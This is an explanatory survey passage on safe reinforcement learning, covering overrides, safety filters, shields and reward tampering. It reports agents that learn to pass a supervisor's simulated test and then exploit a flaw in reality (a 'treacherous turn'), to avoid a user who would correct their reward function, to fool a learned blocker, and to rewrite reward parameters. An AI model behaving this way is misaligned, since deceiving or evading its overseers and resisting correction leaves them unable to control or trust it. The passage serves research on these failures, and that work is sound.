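An agent that loses reward to overrides could respond in two ways. It could steer the environment towards states where overrides reduce its reward less, for instance by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a learner's preference for such policies an adversarial state incentive. It could also shape its policy so that the override doesn't trigger, for instance by avoiding forbidden actions or by developing a network that falsely looks harmless to an inspector. They call a preference for this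 second kind of policy an adversarial policy incentive.

### Four objectives

Without overrides, the four objectives below all lead to an optimal policy for the task. With overrides, they come apart.

The most direct objective is the total reward that the executed actions earn. Evolution strategies pursue it by testing many slightly different policies and moving towards those that earn more. They treat everything between the policy and the score as a black box, so the policy they rate best is the one that earns the most when overrides are in place. This objective creates both incentives, since a policy can raise its score by detouring to the off switch or by changing how it looks to a supervisor.

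Q-learning's objective assumes that the learner takes the best next action, so the override function doesn't appear in it. Langlois and Everitt extend Orseau and Armstrong's result for interruptions to any override function, including one that depends on the whole policy. They show that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be optimal for the same task without overrides, so it has neither incentive.

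Sarsa's objective is the value of a policy, and its two versions use different policies. Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, uses the virtual policy, so its objective also omits the override function. As exploration fades, the virtual policy comes to pick the highest-valued action in every state, so averaging over its choices gives the same result as taking the maximum. Virtual Sarsa thus ends up with Q-learning's values and has neither incentive, although it is on-policy with respect to its own choices.

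Empirical Sarsa draws the next action from the executed policy, $a'\sim P_A(\cdot\mid\pi,s')$. Its values therefore correctly account for overrides that come after an action. But $Q(s,a)$ is the value of $a$ if $a$ is executed, and the agent picks the action with the highest value without accounting for the possibility that this action will itself be overridden. The agent is left with only the adversarial state incentive, which is a reason to avoid states where a supervisor will step in. It has no reason to change which action it selects in those states.

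For some override functions, this last objective has no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with a single state, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, action 2 gives −2 and ends it, and action 3 gives 1 and returns to the same state. If the policy selects action 3 with certainty, the override replaces it with action 2. Suppose the policy always selects action 1. Action 3 is then worth $1+0.9\times 2=2.8$, more than action 1, so the policy should switch to action 3. But once it always selects action 3, that action is worth only $1+0.9\times(-2)=-0.8$, so the policy should switch back to action 1. Mixing actions 1 and 3 isn't a solution either, because action 3 is worth more than 2 whenever its probability is below 1. If a solution exists, Empirical Sarsa converges to it.

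These convergence results also require the agent to keep executing every action in every state. Ordinary $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration doesn't guarantee this under overrides, because a supervisor who always blocks an action prevents the learner from finding out that action's value.

Langlois and Everitt derive the incentives, but not the convergence results, from causal diagrams, graphs that show which variables affect which others. *Discovering Agents* (2022) casts doubt on this method in general, because the same diagram can be read in two ways that give opposite answers. For example, a recommender system might aim to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of its users. Whether it has a reason to change people's opinions depends on how its designers obtained that model, which the diagram doesn't show. *Discovering Agents* also redraws the diagram for modified actions to make clear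 that the agent can't see the result of an override before it decides.

### A supervisor who tests the agent in simulation

Langlois and Everitt designed a small task in which these objectives lead to different policies. The agent first chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. In both places it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, which earns −3.

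Each learner was trained in 100 runs of 10 million steps and arrived at the same policy every time. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task.

| Learner | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
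| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task in both places would average 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa began by behaving honestly, because of their tie-breaking order, and then learned to do worse. They kept exploring during training, so about one time in fifteen the simulated test showed something other than an exploit and the supervisor let the agent act. Those visits taught them that exploiting the flaw in reality earns 3. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept choosing reality although the supervisor stopped them nearly every time. Empirical Sarsa learned that entering reality usually ends in an abort, so it switched to the simulation, where nobody checks it.

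The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. By passing the test, it loses one point in the 10% of episodes that end up in simulation and gets 3 in the others. Langlois and Everitt compare this to Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates until it can safely stop. The evolution strategy needed far more training than the other learners, but it didn't need a model of the supervisor, because policies that passed the test scored higher and the search kept them.

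Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of these learners despite their low reward, because they expose the flaw to the supervisor. This advantage depends on someone examining the aborted episodes and correcting the reward function. All four policies exploit the flaw in reality, so without the supervisor, the Q-learning agent would do as much damage there as the evolved one.

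### Policy gradients under an override

Language-model developers mostly use policy gradients, which that experiment did not include. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, separately on three levers that give rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The override pulls each lever with probability proportional to $e^{-3\pi(a)}$, so the levers the policy favours are the least likely to be pulled.

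Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always selected the lever with a reward of 1, and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy put 65% of its probability on the worst lever and 2% on the best, so the override would mostly pull the best one. It averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its probability almost evenly between the levers with rewards of 1 and 0, and averaged −0.54, the lowest result.

Langlois and Everitt leave a full account of this behaviour to future work, but part of the reason is mathematical. With an override, the expected reward is $\sum_a P_A(a\mid\pi)\,R(a)$, so its gradient includes the effect of the policy on $P_A$. REINFORCE's update contains only $\nabla\log\pi$, which is correct when the policy's own probabilities determine the action. With an override, the update therefore doesn't follow the gradient of total reward, which policy gradient methods are meant to maximize.

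By the same reasoning, tabular REINFORCE would probably not learn the evolution strategy's trick in the simulation task. An episode in reality contains no simulated action, so the update cannot credit one for passing the test. Feedback on exploiting the flaw in simulation would come only from simulated episodes, where exploiting it earns an extra point. A neural network that shares parameters between the two settings might behave differently.

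### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also ran their four learners on modified versions of the off-switch and whisky worlds, 15 times each. Random moves do less harm on their smaller whisky board, so they biased the drunken moves away from the gold.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did the opposite in both cases. Virtual Sarsa's results were the least stable. Individual runs alternated between pressing the button and ignoring it, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

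In both worlds, the agent selects one move and something causes a different one, and none of the learners did what the designers wanted in both. A learner whose value estimates ignore these overrides is easy to interrupt, but it also fails to account for damage it does to itself. Including overrides in the estimates leads a learner to avoid that damage, but also gives it an incentive to disable the switch that interrupts it. A household robot should ignore its owner's occasional pauses but account for the fact that lifting a heavy pan bends its gripper, and neither kind of learner makes that distinction by default.

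### Which action to record

The designer can make the distinction by choosing which action to record in the training data. Suppose a drunken agent selects "right" and stumbles left. If the designer records "left", the stumble counts as an override and Q-learning ignores it. If the designer records "right", the stumble becomes a property of the environment, in which a drunken agent's moves often fail. The Q-learner then learns that being drunk has low value and avoids the flask. A Q-learner can behave well in both environments if the designer records the executed action for interruptions and the selected action for whisky.

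Rainbow's good behaviour in the original off-switch world depended on this choice. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that the update used the move the interruption forced on the agent instead of the move the agent had selected. They also turned off a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up the rewards of several consecutive steps before using an estimate for the rest. With three-step sums, Rainbow was still labelled off-policy, but it quickly learned to avoid the whisky because the sums included the results of the random moves it made after drinking.

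An override can be treated as part of the environment only if it depends solely on the current state and what the policy would do in that state. The simulated test breaks this condition because exploiting the flaw in reality earns 3 or −3 depending on what the agent would do in the simulation. The same action in the same state therefore has no fixed reward. Recording the selected action would give the learner an environment that changes whenever its policy changes.

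The designer also has to know which overrides the agent should notice. That is easy for a flask on a board, but designers cannot classify damage in advance if they did not foresee it. The training system must also distinguish the selected action from the executed one, and a robot with a slipping motor may record only the command it sent.

### Neural networks behind safety filters

Langlois and Everitt used tables and policies with a handful of parameters, in worlds of at most a few dozen cells. Robotics researchers have since used neural networks to study which action to record when the original is overridden, usually because they want a robot to learn while a program called a safety filter replaces its dangerous actions with safe ones.

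Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of handling overridden actions in training on a simulated quadrotor. They tested two versions of PPO, which is on-policy, and three off-policy methods, with ten runs for each. Recording the action the learner selected and subtracting a penalty for each override gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides. Recording the executed action helped when the filter chose the nearest safe action, but hurt when it substituted a random safe one.

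The harm was most prominent with PPO, which assumes that its data comes from the current policy. That policy might almost never have selected the random substitute. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording executed actions only with off-policy methods. The label thus indicates which data a learner can use without its updates going wrong, but it doesn't determine whether the learner comes to avoid overrides.

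The penalty that worked best gives a learner a direct reason to avoid being overridden. This is harmless for the quadrotor, which can avoid the filter only by flying safely. If the learner also had a button that disabled the filter, like the one in the off-switch world, the same penalty would make pressing it more attractive.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a permanent filter need not reduce long-run performance. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, which is possible because the filter's output depends only on the state and the selected action. The theorem assumes that the filter never lets a dangerous action through and never changes a safe one. A policy that is optimal with such a filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks,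 the filtered agents committed no safety violations during training and matched or exceeded the final performance of unfiltered agents.

The guarantee holds only while the filter is in place. If the filter turns a dangerous action into a safe one, both earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the learner to prefer the safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as "an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment". Orseau and Armstrong were concerned with the opposite situation, in which people interrupt the agent during training but may not be there later.

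Markgraf and colleagues also examine treating the filter as the last layer of the policy. Under mild assumptions, both treatments have the same optimal values, but learning proceeds differently. The filter can replace several dangerous actions with the same safe one, so the learner gets no information about which came closest to being safe. In their experiments, this loss of information did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, though suitable corrections removed the disadvantage.

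When the filter is part of the environment, the same problem can stop learning altogether. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. With a penalty for overrides, one of ten runs stalled when the critic (the network that estimates values) learned from executed actions, and none stalled when it learned from selected actions. A critic that learns from executed actions never trains on the selected actions that the filter overrides, yet the policy improves by using the critic's value estimates for selected actions.

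Recent recommendations still conflict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action. *FAITH* (2026) instead updates a PPO policy using the probabilities of the actions the policy selected and the rewards of the filtered episodes, so that the policy adapts to the filter. The filter learns off-policy from stored data, so the same system uses both on-policy and off-policy learning.

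The quadrotor and the pole-balancing cart could not switch off their filters, so these experiments don't show whether a larger network would do so. Some evidence suggests that a learner can defeat a filter without switching it off. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a program trained to recognize and block the agent's dangerous actions.

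## Safe exploration: accidents while learning and after

Exploration is also a kind of override, because a random action sometimes replaces the one the agent would have chosen. If random actions can cause accidents, a learner does better when it takes them into account. Leike and colleagues define safe exploration as respecting safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. Learning about the executed policy makes accidents rarer during the initial period, but it can't prevent the first one.

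### Walking along a cliff

The classic example comes from the *Q-learning* section of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. Gym, a widely used library of test environments, has a version called *Cliff Walking*, with a board of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent takes a random action 10% of the time, and there is no discounting.

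The shortest route goes up one cell, right along the edge and down to the goal, for a total reward of −13. It passes through eleven cells from which a single wrong move leads over the cliff. These are the start, where the wrong move is right, and the ten cells above the cliff, where it is down. A random action is equally likely to be any of the four moves, so the chance of a fall in each of these cells is $0.1\times\tfrac14=0.025$. If we ignore the few random moves that send the agent back or up, the chance of a fall during one crossing is

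$$1-0.975^{11}\approx 0.24.$$

The agent has to start again after each fall, so it falls about once for every three times it reaches the goal. The falls subtract about 32 points per episode, more than twice as many as the walk does.

Walking one row higher takes two more moves. A fall from there requires two random downward moves in succession, a 1 in 1,600 chance from each cell.

Sarsa's estimate for moving right along the edge depends on what the agent does in the next cell, where it steps off the edge 2.5% of the time. The risk of a fall therefore lowers the estimate by about 2.5 points for each cell along the edge, in addition to the penalty for the move. Over ten cells, the risk takes off about 25 points, while using the higher row takes off 2, so Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the board.

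Q-learning also learns from the falls. Its estimate for stepping off the edge converges to −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for the walk that follows. But Q-learning updates the previous move using the value of the best next action, which is to keep going right, so the −113 never affects the estimates for neighbouring cells. In the same way, the reward lost to stumbling never affected the value of drinking the whisky. Q-learning therefore learns the route along the edge, keeps falling off it, and collects less reward than Sarsa during training.

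The gap closes as exploration decreases. If the agent acts randomly in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of moves, it loses about $10\times\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\times 100=250\,\varepsilon$ points to falls along the ten edge cells, so the edge becomes the better route once $\varepsilon$ drops below about 0.8%. If $\varepsilon$ falls gradually to zero, both methods converge to the edge route. If a designer instead trains with 10% exploration and then switches it off for deployment, the Q-learning agent takes the shortest route without falling, while the Sarsa agent makes an unnecessary detour. Sarsa is the better choice if accidents in training do real damage, or if the finished agent will still slip occasionally.

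### Blocking dangerous actions

Sarsa still learns to avoid the cliff only after falling off it. A learner without prior knowledge or a model of its environment can't avoid a dangerous action until it has tried that action or a similar one. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore had a person watch an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and block any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The system replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalized the agent. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

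Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues treated certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. When catastrophic actions were blocked, the number fell to zero in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the rate fell about fifty-fold, from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

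Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level and score more points. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of dying. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to get killed by waiting in the top right corner, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The agent's death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels took twenty minutes and reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

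With penalties but no blocking, the Pong agent mostly avoided the forbidden zone but never stopped entering it. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained agent still attempted the forbidden move while the Blocker was protecting it, and found 0.012 attempts per episode. The rate was 0.079 when they removed the randomness from the agent's choices but let it continue learning, 0.003 when they stopped the learning but kept the randomness, and zero when they did both. They attribute the continued attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids catastrophes sees few new examples of them, so it can forget to avoid them. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

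So the cliff-walking result, in which accidents stop once exploration stops, doesn't hold for a neural network that keeps learning. The Pong agent used A3C, an on-policy method that discards its experience after each update. *FAITH* addresses forgetting by training its safety critic, the network that predicts danger, off-policy from a store of old unsafe and near-miss experiences.

The human approach also took a lot of human time. The person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, and the untrained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. A trained agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the agent had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

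A shield avoids this work by using a model of the environment to identify dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank with a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 2 litres can enter the tank each second, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It has to act this early because by 98 litres it may be too late to prevent an overflow.

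*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides software that adds shields to standard training programs. For each action, the shield calculates the probability of an eventual accident if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and it blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit, such as 5%. The agent doesn't actually follow this safest policy. It can take another permitted risk at the next step, so the total risk over an episode can exceed the limit. Somebody also has to write the model of the environment that the calculation uses, which Pranger and Könighofer identify as the main remaining obstacle.

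### What a blocked learner learns

Langlois and Everitt note that if a supervisor overrides an agent only during training, the policy should not rely on the supervisor. Whether the policy learns to rely on it depends on how the trainer credits the blocked action, for example when a blocker turns every step off a cliff into a step to the right.

If the trainer records "down" with the reward for moving right, both moves get the same estimate, as with the permanent filters described earlier, and the agent depends on the blocker. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* accepts this outcome, in which the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", provided the shield stays on after training.

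If the trainer records "right", the agent learns nothing about "down". If its table starts with zeros, experience makes the other entries negative but leaves "down" at zero, so the agent tries to step off the cliff whenever it reaches the edge. Q-learning's maximum also passes the zero back to earlier cells, which makes the edge look like the best place to be. If the table had started at −200, the agent would have avoided the step, also without any evidence about it. If the learner has the shield's list of allowed actions, it can take the maximum over those alone, as Krasowski and colleagues describe, and the false zero then has no effect as long as the shield remains.

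If the trainer adds a penalty for "down", the agent learns to avoid the step without falling. This is why Saunders and colleagues penalized blocked actions. Markgraf and colleagues report that penalties proportional to the size of the correction often work better than constant ones, since the learner can then tell how far it was from a safe action.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested how agents trained with a shield, which blocks unsafe actions, perform once it is removed. The agent controlled a snake that eats apples and has to avoid a rival snake. During training, every shielded agent outperformed the unshielded one. Without the shield, the policies from unshielded training earned more reward and broke the safety rules less often than those from shielded training. Shielded agents that had received no feedback about their blocked actions had not learned the rules.

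Robotics researchers now use both penalties and substitute actions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two methods for training physical robots with human takeovers. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the robot can learn even from a person whose corrections are poor. HIL-SERL stores the corrections and replays them as demonstrations. RLIF's negative reward, like the quadrotor's override penalty, would encourage a robot to hide from its operator if it were able to.

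Other designers keep the filter permanently. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), each robot policy is trained and deployed with the same filter. Training includes the effects of every correction, so the policy learns tactics that rarely trigger one.

### Actions missing from the data

The false zero in the table is a simple case of the main problem in offline learning. Q-learning needs an estimate for every action to find the maximum, but the fixed log an offline agent learns from contains no evidence about actions nobody took. Offline learning still looks attractive for safety because the agent doesn't have to try anything dangerous.

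Suppose a warehouse robot learns from a log in which all the robots drove slowly over a wet floor. Driving slowly is worth 5, and the network estimates this correctly. It also produces an estimate for driving fast, which never occurs in the log. Its guess is 8, perhaps because driving fast worked well on dry floors, while the true value is −20. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no immediate reward, Q-learning computes the value of moving onto the wet floor as

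$$0.9\times\max(5,\,8)=7.2$$

instead of 4.5. The error then spreads to the step before, which gets $0.9\times 7.2\approx 6.5$ instead of about 4.1. A robot that learned online would drive fast, crash and lower its estimate. Offline, no crash ever corrects the estimate, and the robot first tests it in deployment.

This can happen even if the network isn't optimistic on average. If ten untried actions all have a true value of 0 and the network's guesses have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest guess averages about 1.5, because it belongs to whichever action the network overrates most. Sutton and Barto show a mild version of this maximization bias in online learning. An agent can go right for a reward of 0, or left for a noisy reward that averages −0.1. Q-learning at first strongly favours left, because a few lucky results make it look better.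 Further experience corrects most of the error, but an offline learner can't gather any. A reward model can similarly overrate a response unlike anything in its training data.

### Conservative value estimates

Offline methods address the problem in three main ways. They can keep the policy close to the one that produced the log, so that it rarely picks an untried action. They can lower the value estimates for untried actions, or they can avoid evaluating those actions.

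Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the estimates. A common version adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the log and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest estimate in a state, whether or not the log contains that action, and the second is the average estimate for the actions in the log. On the wet floor, the bracket is $\log(e^8+e^5)-5\approx 3.05$. Its gradient is about +0.95 for driving fast and −0.95 for driving slowly, so training lowers the estimate for fast driving and raises the one for slow driving. The squared error pulls the estimate for slow driving back towards 5, because the log contains evidence about it. The log has no data on fast driving, so the squared error doesn't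 counter the penalty there, and the estimate keeps falling until the robot prefers to drive slowly.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an action outside the log. It estimates the value of a state with a lopsided squared error, which might penalize an estimate nine times as heavily for being too low as for being too high. Suppose the robots in the log drove slowly half the time and waited the other half, and that driving slowly is worth 5 and waiting is worth 1. The estimate $v$ settles where $0.9\,(5-v)=0.1\,(v-1)$, at 4.6. The estimate is close to the value of the better recorded action and cannot exceed it. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage.

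All these methods favour familiar actions, which are not always safe. If the robots in the log often drove recklessly and the reward doesn't reflect the damage, a conservative learner will imitate them. It will also ignore better actions that aren't in the log. Constrained reinforcement learning addresses reckless driving by measuring damage separately and limiting its expected total. But a limit on the average still allows individual accidents. A cap of 0.05 crashes per trip, for instance, permits a crash on one trip in twenty.

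### Training with a filter and deploying without it

A recent experiment shows how much the treatment of missing actions matters. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of simulated robots to cross an arena without colliding. During training, a filter changed each unsafe set of moves by the smallest amount needed to keep the robots clear of one another and of obstacles. After training, they removed the filter.

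Gadipudi and colleagues compared IQL with soft actor-critic (SAC), whose policy moves towards whatever actions its critic rates highest. Both methods are off-policy, and both trained behind the same filter. IQL was designed for offline learning, but here it learned from a growing store of filtered experience, using only the safe actions the robots executed. Without the filter, SAC's robots collided in 98.3% of episodes and IQL's in 8.0%. The researchers say SAC failed because it overvalued unsafe actions whose consequences the filter had corrected.

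Penalties helped less than the earlier examples might suggest. Giving SAC an intervention penalty and a reward for keeping clear of obstacles reduced collisions to 44.0%, but only 11.4% of the robots reached their goals. Every route to the goal in a crowded arena passes close to an obstacle, so this reward discouraged the robots from crossing at all.

IQL's remaining collisions have a different cause. The filter prevented near-collisions as well as collisions, so the stored experience lacked whole situations, and a method that values recorded actions correctly still has nothing to learn from there. Gadipudi and colleagues filled this gap by generating artificial situations in which robots were about to collide. They asked the filter for a safe move in each one and trained the policy to imitate it, a step they call filter distillation. No robot had to enter these situations. They also tested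 the policies, which had trained with three robots, on teams of sixteen:

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with filter distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL with filter distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Filter distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

Distillation alone had the fewest collisions in the larger teams, but only 92.6% of its robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for IQL with distillation. Its policy only imitates the filter's corrections to a simple controller, so it can't use reward to improve.

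Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on collisions for robots that can set their velocity directly. Let $\nu$ be the amount by which the policy's move violates one of the filter's constraints, $\rho$ the safety margin around that obstacle or robot, and $\alpha$ a constant that sets how quickly the filter lets robots approach it. At any step, the probability of a collision involving that constraint is at most

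$$\frac{C\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}$$

where the average is over the situations used for distillation. The constant $C$ limits how much more often the robots encounter any kind of situation in deployment than distillation samples it. If near-collisions are fifty times as common in deployment, $C$ is at least 50 and the guarantee is at least fifty times weaker. The same sort of constant appears in the theory of offline learning, where the log fixes which situations the data covers. With distillation, the designer can choose them.

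The bound doesn't fully cover robots with momentum, such as those in the table, so Gadipudi and colleagues relied on tests for these. They flew their policies with no filter on teams of three and five small quadrotors, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

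## Planning agents whose reward function can be changed

The learners described so far adapt to interruptions and accidents that appear in their training data. An agent that plans with a model of the world can anticipate events, including changes to its own reward function, and act before they happen. If designers intend to correct that function later, the agent may plan to avoid the correction or to make its own changes to the function.

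Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem on a small board where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, the reward parameters, set what each object is worth:

$$R_t=\theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta^{\text{rock}}_t\times(\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

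The designers want diamonds, but the initial parameters reward rocks. A user occupies the cell just below the agent's starting position. If the agent crosses that cell, the parameters change to their intended values, 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also walk around the user. Two more cells hold the parameters, and stepping on one switches its parameter between −1 and 1.

A standard agent maximizes the rewards it will receive, each computed with the parameters in force at the time. Its best plan is to set both parameters to 1 and then push everything, including rocks, into the goal area. It needs no special drive to tamper, because its actions can change the parameters like any other part of the world.

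### Judging the future by today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in his design for the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The agent predicts future states as before, but scores all of them with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. At time $k$, the agent maximizes

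$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\theta_k)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\theta_t).$$

Changing the parameters no longer raises the score directly, because the sum does not use the new values. But the new values still affect which actions the agent takes later, and so which states it reaches. The planner therefore needs an assumption about who will choose those actions.

A change-considering planner predicts that its later self will follow whatever reward function it has at that time. A change-ignoring planner assumes that it will keep pursuing its current reward function, although it will replan whenever the function changes. Everitt and colleagues call these designs TI-considering and TI-ignoring, where TI stands for the time inconsistency that arises when an agent's goals change partway through a plan. The change-ignoring design adapts Orseau and Armstrong's approach to interruption.

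Suppose a robot has ten steps left and can carry one rock and one diamond into the goal area at each step. Its faulty reward parameters are 1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, so it carries only rocks. Its direct route passes the user after three steps, and the user would then correct the parameters so that it carries only diamonds. The robot loses one step of work if it avoids the user. It also loses only one step if it takes a route around the user that flips the diamond parameter to 1, and it would then carry both objects from that point on.

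| Who is scoring the plan | Pass the user | Avoid the user | Flip the diamond parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 3 + 7 = 10 | 9 | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| Change-considering planner | 3 − 7 = −4 | 9 | 9 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Change-ignoring planner | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Designers | −3 + 7 = 4 | −9 | 0 |

The standard agent flips the parameter. The change-considering planner leaves it unchanged because its later self would waste effort on diamonds, and it avoids the user for the same reason. The change-ignoring planner wrongly predicts that it will carry rocks for ten steps, so it passes the user, who can then correct it.

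On the original board, the change-considering planner likewise avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the change-ignoring planner ends up gathering diamonds, but only because the user is already on its route. If reaching the user took an extra step, the change-ignoring planner would value the visit at 9 and staying on its route at 10, so it would never visit the user to be corrected.

The change-considering planner doesn't always protect its reward function, either. If the correction came after eight steps, accepting it would be worth 8 − 2 = 6, more than a detour that used up five steps. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports simulations in which an agent of this kind fails to preserve its reward function.

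### Do Sarsa and Q-learning correspond to these planners?

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) drew an apparently clean divide between off-policy algorithms, which usually ignore changes to themselves, and on-policy algorithms, which take them into account in at least some settings. By 2021, Everitt and colleagues had made the narrower suggestion that some variants of Sarsa "may be naturally" change-considering and that Q-learning may be naturally change-ignoring. The restriction to some variants matters because Langlois and Everitt had shown that Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides as completely as Q-learning does.

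The comparison also covers only the half of the design that concerns later actions. Q-learning assumes that these will be the best ones, but it adds up the rewards it actually receives. If its actions can change how those rewards are computed, it has the same reason to tamper as the standard agent. Everitt and Hutter found no obvious way for a learner without an explicit model of the world to score the future by its current reward function, and left the question open.

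Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) offer a practical answer in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their version of the rocks-and-diamonds world has a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, learned to exploit such loopholes in this and their three other board tasks. Their method adds a check to DDQN. When a reward differs from what the learner's reward model predicts, the method trains one copy of the learner with the new experience and another without it. It then scores both policies using the learner's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if the policy trained with it scores lower.

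Over ten runs of each of seven tasks, including three with simulated robots, this method performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward. Comparing the policies after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking, because the policy changes only once the value estimates already favour the new behaviour, so the method had to look well ahead. It also needs initial data free of hacking. In one board task, 300 steps of training in a version without the loophole were enough, but without them the method did no better than plain DDQN.

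The result is a change-considering planner built around an off-policy learner. It predicts how an experience will change its later policy and judges that policy by the standards it has now. If a user's correction contradicted what the learner already valued, it could fail this test as a hack does. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences.

### What the no-tampering results assume

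Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that the only reason a change-considering planner could have to influence its reward function is to preserve it, while a change-ignoring planner has no reason to influence it. Both results require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, the planner might rewrite it to convince them that the planner will cooperate.

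The reward must also depend on the state of the world, not on the later reward parameters. A reward function that added a bonus for every software update would give either planner a reason to seek updates.

The result for change-considering planners also requires that the parameters carry no information about how the world will behave. Otherwise the planner might change them to learn something from the user's reaction. A change-ignoring planner doesn't need this condition if it plans as if it will never see the later parameters.

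Even if all these conditions hold, an agent can feed false information to its reward function without changing it. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have reached its destination. The results also concern only the agent's reasons for acting, so they don't rule out accidental changes to the reward function.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

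An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), assessed the change-considering planner much more favourably. It considers agents that can replace their own policy or their utility function, which scores how good each outcome is. In its example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that sets the agent's utility to 1 forever, whatever happens on the board.

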